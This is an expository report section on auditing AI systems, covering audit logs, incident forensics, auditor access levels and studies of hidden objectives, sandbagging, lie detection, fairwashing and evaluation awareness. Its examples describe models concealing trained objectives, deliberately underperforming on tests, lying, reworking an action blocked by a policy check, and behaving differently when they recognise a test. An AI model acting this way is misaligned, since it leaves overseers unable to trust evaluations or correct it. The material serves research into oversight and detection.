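The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor had taken ten CVs and put 30 different names on each, the 300 results might depend mostly on the ten CVs. In the worst case they would count as only ten trials, and the upper limit would be 26%. Running one CV 300 times through a model that always returns the same answer to the same input amounts to a single trial. Similarly, one person who applies for five jobs should not count as five people in a comparison of interview rates. The trials also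 need to resemble real use, since 300 CVs from office workers reveal little about how the system treats warehouse applicants.

An auditor may also miss failures that did occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it reports no harm. In the name test, the system might answer "interview" for both copies of a CV although one barely passed, and an auditor who saw only the answers would record no failure. If a check catches only half of the failures, 300 trials with no recorded failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

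### Auditability and reviewability

Auditability means the features of a system and its records that make a complete and reliable audit possible. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, listed it with fairness, explainability and safety as one of four kinds of technology that can support trust. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish it from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. Transparency means that information about a system is available, and explainability means that people can understand how the system works. If a company published all its code but kept no logs, its system would be fairly transparent but hard to audit. An auditor who has good records and permission to test a model can check many criteria even if nobody can explain the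 model.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the related idea of reviewability from English administrative law. When someone challenges a public body's decision, the court generally asks whether the body followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. For instance, the decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. The body has no general duty to give reasons. By analogy, a reviewer can check which factors designers chose for a model, what data they trained it on and what users entered, without understanding the model's inner workings.

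A decision process is reviewable if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records that others need to assess all of it. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

- commissioning, which covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying in components
- model building, from collecting data to testing
- decision-making, which includes deployment, use and the consequences for people
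- investigation, meaning audits and disclosure

Commissioning is easy to overlook because it happens before there is any model to examine. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected as intellectual property. They recommend arrangements that let a buyer audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. The retailer should ask for such a clause before it signs the contract.

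Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. An incomplete record may lead readers to look for a fault in the wrong place, while a huge one threatens people's privacy and can make the important facts hard to find. Staff often do not think to record organisational decisions, a problem Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Verma and colleagues add that AI developers, who may be working on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as slow and optional.

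### Building records that an auditor can use

Ojewale and colleagues turn these ideas into a working design. Software writes an entry to a shared log whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures a model. Managers add their decisions to the same log, including approvals, exceptions to normal controls and the reasons for both. Every entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment it concerns, so an auditor can retrieve the history of one version and check whether managers approved it before launch.

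They illustrate this with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could quickly look up which version the customer used, what instructions it was running on and who had approved it. They would still have to analyse the logs and interview staff to learn why it gave bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues have published the software as an open-source proof of concept, so its value in a real investigation is still unknown.

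AI agents, which act by sending emails, querying databases or making payments, need more detailed records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. A log of those two actions might look harmless, but it omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and the agent changed the text and tried again before a person approved it. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent acted properly or worked around the check.

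Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, an auditor cannot decide from the log whether the agent followed it. For example, if a rule requires a person's approval before each payment but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor could not tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many payments it contained. Developers therefore need to know the audit criteria before they design the log.

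Auditors also need to know that nobody has altered the records. Nian and colleagues grade this protection on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log accepts new entries but does not allow deletion or reordering.
- Level 2: each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain.
- Level 3: digital signatures let outsiders verify the records without relying on the original system.

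In one set of measurements, checking an agent's actions before it carried them out and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a weak reason to omit these safeguards. But tamper-evident records only protect against changes made after an entry is written, so an entry that was false from the start can still have a valid signature.

To make a test reproducible, auditors should save its inputs, the scoring code, and the model's version and settings. Many language models choose words partly at random, so auditors should also run each test several times and report how much the results vary.

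*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability one of its principles for agents and divides responsibility for it. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Organisations that deploy agents should protect and monitor the logs. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the combined audit trail coherent.

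Long logs are hard to search. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method in which an auditor asks a question in plain language, such as where the agent got a payment address, and a small open model ranks the earlier entries by how likely they are to contain the answer. On a standard measure of how highly the true source is ranked, the method scored up to 40.9% better than other methods using open models. The rankings are leads for the auditor to check, because the model that produces them is usually not the one that acted.

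### Investigating after an incident

Records matter most when something has already gone wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an invented incident at a financial advice firm. The firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted document among those the assistant consults, malicious instructions hidden in its input, a model update or weak controls on transactions. Three parties investigate:

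| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Logs, prompts, customer history, the assistant's documents | The documents alone do not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
| The model's provider | The model's weights, training configuration and fine-tuning data, used to adapt the model | Tampered examples in the fine-tuning data probably caused the steering (high confidence) |
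| An outside regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause may lie in the model or in its inputs (low confidence) |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box", but in this report's terms the firm has outside-the-box access to its own deployment. They also remind investigators to consider that there may have been no attack, because a system that works as designed can still cause harm.

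Some of this evidence disappears quickly. The contents of a chip's memory may last for less than one request, and the exact text given to the model is usually lost unless someone logged it. The assistant's documents change as staff update them. Model weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but the provider usually keeps them, and the firm that first notices the harm can't get them. Investigators should therefore start by collecting the shortest-lived evidence they can get, and ask the provider early to preserve the rest.

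In the example, the provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator examines it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to report serious incidents, but it does not define such an attestation. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed investigation procedure across a set of real cases.

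### Audit cards

Readers of an audit report also need to know how the auditors worked. A finding of "no bias" deserves more confidence from a team that had two months and the training data than from one that had three days and black-box access. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of these conditions, which can be a separate document or part of a longer report. It covers six subjects:

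- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they assessed, for what purpose, and what would make the results obsolete
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The retailer's card would be far more informative than the label "audited for fairness" if it stated that the retailer paid an outside firm, which spent two weeks testing version 3 of the model with black-box access, and that the results no longer apply if anyone retrains the model or moves the 0.6 cut-off.

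Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each subject. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they assessed, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only seven gave any details of access or resources, and none stated what would make its results obsolete. Reporting varied even within one company, as the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. Existing rules gave companies little reason to improve, since only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

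The scores measure how fully a report describes an assessment, so an honest report of a poor assessment can score well. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that small audit teams may not have time to fill in the cards, and that readers may be unable to check the information on them. They point out that other fields deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

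## Experiments on how much access auditors need

Auditors can use records only if they are allowed to see them, and companies limit what auditors see. In 2024, Cen and Alur argued that black-box access is the minimum auditors need, while Casper and colleagues argued that it is insufficient. Their arguments rested on general considerations and earlier research. In newer work, researchers test the question directly by building models with known faults, giving auditors different kinds of access and counting how often the auditors find the faults.

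### The two positions

Cen and Alur favor black-box tests for largely practical reasons. The code and training data stay with the company, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle. The tests are cheap enough to repeat often, and they can be run before launch and on cases that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur would give auditors more access where the evidence requires it, but they doubt that auditors often need to see the whole development process, because a method meant for thousands of systems can't be tailored to each one.

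Casper and colleagues object that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. If the company has put filters around the model, the auditor cannot study the model and the filters separately. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations often do not match what produced the answer.

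Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only hold many conversations and report that none showed pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't, the model has little to base its pandering on, and this finding is stronger evidence than many conversations without pandering. It is only as strong as the method used to read the activations, however, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short period of further training that can bring out abilities the model does not normally show. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor trace a fault to its cause, such as an unrepresentative group of people who supplied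 the training examples.

Part of the disagreement is about purpose, since Cen and Alur are considering routine checks on many systems, while Casper and colleagues are considering a thorough examination of one. Experiments can measure what an auditor gains from each additional level of access, but they can't settle which purpose matters more.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, made the most systematic attempt so far to test how much access auditors need. (Cen had earlier argued for the black-box minimum.) They point out that the debate about access overlooks auditors' need for data and computing power.

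Their method replaces the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The researchers fix how much the probe may use of three resources:

- model access, which starts with the model's final answer, then adds its numerical score and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries to the model
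- compute, measured by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe

They train the probe under those limits, score it on cases not used in training, and repeat this for every combination of the three. A "level curve" joins the combinations that score equally well, like a contour line on a map. If a level curve runs from little access and many queries to deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade access for queries. Goyal and colleagues call the terms of this trade an exchange rate.

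#### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe estimated how far a model's average prediction differed between two groups, a gap like the one between men's and women's interview rates. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, including the person's group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups alike and others for treating them differently, so that the gaps varied widely.

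When the probe was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (4 to 10 percentage points). Enlarging the probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. An auditor who cannot tell whether the retailer's 5-point gap is due to chance needs more CVs, and the model's weights would add little.

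#### Detecting substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In the retailer's case, the auditor might submit a woman's CV and receive the result for a similar man's. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task.

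They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the probe ranks every false response above every honest one.

With the final answers alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an answer of "interview" contains no information about the CV that produced it. Averaged over the other settings, adding the model's score raised the result by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the probe to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still contains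 details that later layers discard.

More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. The task also assumes that the developer passes on genuine internal values from the substituted input, so it does not cover a developer who invents those values too. Goyal and colleagues, however, expect several consistent layers to be harder to fake than one answer.

#### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies and honest replies. In each conversation, the model received hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive, and then a user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered wrongly a question that it otherwise got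 right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by about 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. Access helped more with some models than others. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. On Mistral's model, it scored 0.78 from text alone, and full access added 0.21. A rule on access based on Gemma alone would therefore give auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

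Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie absent from their training. In one, the model denies knowing something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gives a different answer under pressure than it does in neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For answers changed under pressure, it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. More training examples usually made this worse. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie, which is of little use when it lies for another reason.

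When lies are rare, even a detector with a score of 0.99 can raise mostly false alarms. It might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 1 reply in 100 is a lie, then out of 10,000 replies it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

#### What an exchange rate can and cannot buy

Lie detection is the clearest example of extra data substituting for access. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer, and for Mistral's model it could make up for it completely. With substituted answers, however, no number of queries could replace access as long as the probe saw only final answers.

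Goyal and colleagues hope that such figures will help auditors and companies negotiate. A company that refuses to reveal its model's activations might offer more queries instead, and the auditor could work out whether those were a fair substitute for the activations in answering the question at hand. They want auditing rules to specify all three resources for each purpose, whereas most current proposals specify only access.

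Auditors should not expect the same rates in real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, whereas the retailer's model reads whole CVs. The researchers also trained the probes for those tasks on more than 1,000 similar models whose correct answers they knew, while a real auditor usually has one model and does not know the correct answer. Each point in their charts shows the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which makes every combination look better than an auditor could expect. However, a cleverer method might achieve more with the same resources. The deepest access in the experiment was to hidden layers. The probes could not fine-tune the model or read its training data and documents, so the experiment did not test much of what Casper and colleagues ask for.

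### Finding planted flaws by queries alone

Black-box auditing did well in an experiment on models trained with real medical data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a trial of more than 19,000 patients. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients, reversing the effect of a known risk factor, or adding a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. The auditor, a language model called GPT-6 Astra, could write code to query a model but could not look inside it. It audited each model three times without being told which ones were flawed.

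It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

The auditor also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to pass, while 15% of the 1,089 did not appear in the model at all. When the auditor found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first, which would help a reader sort the list. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, so a long list of problems did not mean that a model was flawed.

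Two features of the design made black-box auditing easier. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how well the auditor would find other kinds. The models also returned a precise risk for every patient. If the retailer's model returns only "interview" or "reject", an auditor learns much less from each query, and getting the underlying score would count as grey-box access. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks, but this barely improved its description of them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find one.

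### Auditing games with human teams

A stroke model has 25 inputs and one output, whereas a language model accepts any text and may show a fault only in certain conversations. Researchers test auditors of language models with "auditing games", in which one group trains a model to have a secret trait and another group tries to find out what it is.

In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model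 failed.

This result supports the case for deeper access, but it comes from one model and one team without such access, which might have failed for other reasons. It also does not separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. If the training data described the objective, a team could have found it by searching the data, without examining the model's activations.

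Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem involving sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking test could stay below the threshold at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, conducted the study with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic.

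A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on certain tests under set conditions. The other three were honest, though two had harmless quirks meant to mislead investigators. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. It had white-box access to the weights from the start, but could not train the models in the first phase.

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had correctly classified one of five models. It suspected all three honest models and said it would deploy only one model, which was in fact sandbagging. Linear probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, had correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models. But the probes also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

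In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on a few correct answers. It classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but the team ran out of time before trying this on every model and test. The method also improved some honest models, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly as a precaution, to remove any sandbagging before the test.

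The game shows that white-box access helps auditors little without tools they have learned to trust. It involved only one blue team and a few models, which the red team had deliberately made misleading, so it does not establish how often such audits would fail. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked. The rules also denied the blue team any information about training. In a real company, complete training records might have exposed the trick quickly, and auditors would need outside-the-box access to read them.

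### Automated games with many models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. People are expensive and can't play the same game again once they know the answer. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

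Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. It succeeded in 52% to 58% with the three best tools, which were black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, sent them to the audited model and returned all the results. With a tool that required the agent to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it seldom used that tool well.

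White-box tools gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

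For individual behaviours, the agent's success could depend on the tool it used. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one such model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (a white-box tool that splits activations into features a person can name), and 15 of 16 with two of the black-box tools. When a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, no white-box tool helped, but with one black-box tool the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

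The best black-box tools in these experiments required more than a public chat window. They let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's side of the conversation, or drop the chat format altogether. This still counts as black-box access because the agent sees only text, but auditors would have to ask for these options specifically. The agent also ran on a small model that newer systems have surpassed, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

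### When looking inside adds information

A white-box tool can appear useful when it only repeats what the model would have told the auditor anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a secret rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest got no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others.

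| Model's training in explanation | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanations | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Reading the explanations worked better than any white-box tool when they were truthful, but it misled the agent when they were false, and looking inside the model then helped. Only tools that estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision gave a reliable benefit. Sparse autoencoders and several other well-known methods added almost nothing, because they mostly detected which facts were present in the input, whether or not the rule used them.

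Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting the model's next decision, Y, from the information in brackets. D stands for the decisions already seen, V for the model's explanation and W for the output of the white-box tool. I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and the new input, X. If W reveals nothing new, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A company that argues against white-box access is in effect claiming that I is small for the question being audited. This is plausible if the auditor is measuring a fairness gap, but much less so if the auditor is checking whether the model gives false reasons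 for its decisions.

The gain also depended on the number of queries. With three decisions instead of ten, the best tool added about 10 percentage points when explanations were missing or false, and its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. Here too, more access could partly make up for less data. But the experiment probably favours white-box tools, because the agent could not choose its own queries. A real auditor could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, as in the test with two CVs that differ only in the name.

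The white-box tool was much better than the agent that saw only decisions at identifying which facts the rule used. For models with no training in explanation, the tool scored 78.4 and the agent 61.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed facts and wrong ones. For the retailer's principle, knowing whether the model relies on signs of an applicant's sex may matter more than predicting its next answer.

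The usefulness of white-box tools may also depend on the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases planted in medical language models. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias.

All these games use faults that researchers planted, usually by briefly training the model on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such faults may leave clearer traces in a model than faults that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviour that arose naturally. The success rates are therefore better for comparing tools than for predicting how often a real audit would succeed.

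### Matching access to the question

The table gives the least access that would let an auditor make a serious attempt at each question.

| Audit question | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do two groups get different results? | Black-box, with enough queries | Goyal and colleagues: deeper access cut the error by at most 0.03 |
| Does a small prediction model have a known kind of flaw? | Black-box, if the model returns a precise number; otherwise grey-box | Liu and Yang: 69 of 72 audits succeeded, with many doubtful alarms |
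| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | At least grey-box; hidden layers help | Goyal and colleagues: chance performance from final answers alone |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | One hidden layer, plus labelled examples of the same kind of lie | Goyal and colleagues: AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies, 0.67 on new ones |
| Does a language model have a hidden tendency? | Black-box with more control than a chat window; white-box as a supplement | Sheshadri and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues: white-box tools helped in some settings |
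| Is a model concealing an ability? | White-box, with permission to fine-tune | Taylor and colleagues: still only two of five models correct |
| Why does a fault exist, and who knew about it? | Outside-the-box | Casper and colleagues: an argument, not yet an experiment |

Casper and colleagues note that de facto white-box access would be enough for fine-tuning. To detect substituted answers, auditors could use a cryptographic proof that the right model produced the answer instead of access to its hidden layers.

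Few auditors can choose how much access they get. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different auditors typically have: black-box for outside researchers and civil society groups, grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, grey-box or white-box for regulators, and white-box for a company's own staff. A journalist can therefore measure whether the retailer's model favours men if the model accepts test applications, but an outsider needs the developer's cooperation, or a legal power to demand access, to check for concealed abilities or find out who approved the launch.

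## Experiments on false evidence and on proof without disclosure

An auditor learns little about a deployed system if the auditee shows them something else. Deeper access makes this easier to detect, but companies have legitimate reasons to limit it. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even black-box access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities into a rival model. Researchers have therefore studied how far false evidence can mislead an auditor, and how an auditee could prove a result without revealing the model or data behind it.

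### Fairwashing

Audit evidence can be wrong without anyone intending it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, errors in the data researchers received undermined their published work.

In fairwashing, a company deliberately manipulates the evidence to make its system look fairer than it is. One form is the substituted answers that Goyal and colleagues' probes could not detect from final answers alone.

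Whether an audit catches manipulation depends on what the company must disclose. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes "hard" manipulation, where developers edit a model's parameters directly, from "soft" manipulation, where they make a self-serving choice among the models they have trained. An auditor cannot detect hard manipulation by querying the model, but can find it with access to both the code and the training data. Soft manipulation is harder to catch because the chosen model really was produced by training, so an auditor who repeats the training with the same code and data will get a matching result.

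The suggested remedy is to combine pre-registration with audits of the code and data. The retailer's supplier might state before training that it will choose the most accurate model that meets the 80% criterion, and the auditor could later check the choice against that rule. The analysis assumes that developers avoid forgery because the penalties would be severe. An auditor has less reason to rely on that assumption where penalties are light.

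### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied a company that passes an audit with a fair model and then switches to a less fair one. Applied to the retailer, their assumptions are as follows:

- The auditor has black-box access, and knows every applicant's sex and the type of model in use.
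- The company knows that the auditor is measuring the gap between men's and women's interview rates.
- The company returns the model's real answers during the audit.
- It may later switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers on every CV the auditor tried. If those answers changed, the auditor could resubmit the CVs and notice.

The auditor wants to know how far the gap could move after such a switch. Godinot and colleagues measure this by the "μ-diameter", the largest difference in the gap between any two models that fit the recorded answers. For a type of model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, they proved that

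μ-diameter = 2 − (q₁ + q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of all men and all women whose CVs the auditor tried. The gap can run from −1, when only women get interviews, to 1, when only men do. A diameter of 2 therefore means that the audit guarantees nothing.

The formula follows from the two most extreme switches. In one, the new model accepts every untested man and rejects every untested woman, and in the other it does the reverse. The men's acceptance rate differs by 1 − q₁ between the two cases and the women's by 1 − q₂, and these differences add up to the diameter.

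Suppose the retailer has 20,000 male and 20,000 female applicants, and the auditor tests 2,000 of each and finds that half of those tested in each group get interviews. The diameter is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. After a switch, the interview rate for either sex could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. To guarantee that the gap moves by less than 10 percentage points, the auditor would have to test more than 95% of all applicants.

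The formula depends only on the number of CVs tested in each group, so no way of choosing them can beat random sampling. An auditor who does not know the type of model cannot beat it either, because any pattern of answers is then possible. Godinot and colleagues extend the conclusion to models that can fit any answers on a limited set of cases and still do well on the rest, as many large models can.

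Less flexible models leave less room, but that room can still be substantial. In one simulation, a model memorised the answers to some of 1,000 possible cases and answered "no" to the others. When it could memorise 500, even the best choice of 300 queries left a diameter of about 1.

Godinot and colleagues also tried 500 configurations of four common types of model on three public datasets of 395 to 22,268 records, and audited a random tenth of each dataset. They measured a model type's capacity by how well it could fit random answers. The gap could move further in model types with higher capacity, and on two of the datasets the diameter came close to 2. Simple linear models were much safer on the larger datasets, but on the smallest one even they could fit the data, which made them harder to audit too.

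These are worst cases, and a company would rarely want a model that rejects every woman the auditor did not test. The experiments covered only yes-or-no classifiers trained on tables of data, not language models. The theorem is also consistent with ordinary sampling statistics. Testing 2,000 randomly chosen CVs from each sex gives a good estimate of the current model's gap, but no guarantee about the model that replaces it. An auditor can limit this danger by returning later with new CVs.

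### Comparing the audit with real use

An auditor can also compare the audited model with data the auditee did not supply. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, what companies share with researchers sometimes does not match what users experience.

For the retailer, the auditor could ask applicants for their CVs and the letters they received, then submit the same CVs through the channel the company provided for the audit. If the results differed in 5% of cases, 100 comparisons would reveal at least one mismatch more than 99% of the time. A mismatch could indicate fraud, but the supplier might also have updated the model or a recruiter might have overruled it, so the auditor would need the logs to find the cause. Applicants who volunteer may also differ from those who don't, so a perfect match among volunteers would leave some doubt about everyone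 else.

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' success rates in safety evaluations with their success rates on similar decisions in production, meaning real use. The decisions arose during long tasks, when an AI agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to choose what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in practice. Hsu and Arnesen suspect that the models often misunderstood what the evaluations were testing.

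### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It weakens behavioural evidence because a test predicts real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. The evidence can therefore be misleading even if nobody at the company intends to deceive. The retailer's classifier cannot recognise a test, but a recruitment tool built on a language model might.

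The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not show how often the model was convinced that it was being tested or how often it changed its behaviour.

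Anthropic published a narrower measure for the same model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

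Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

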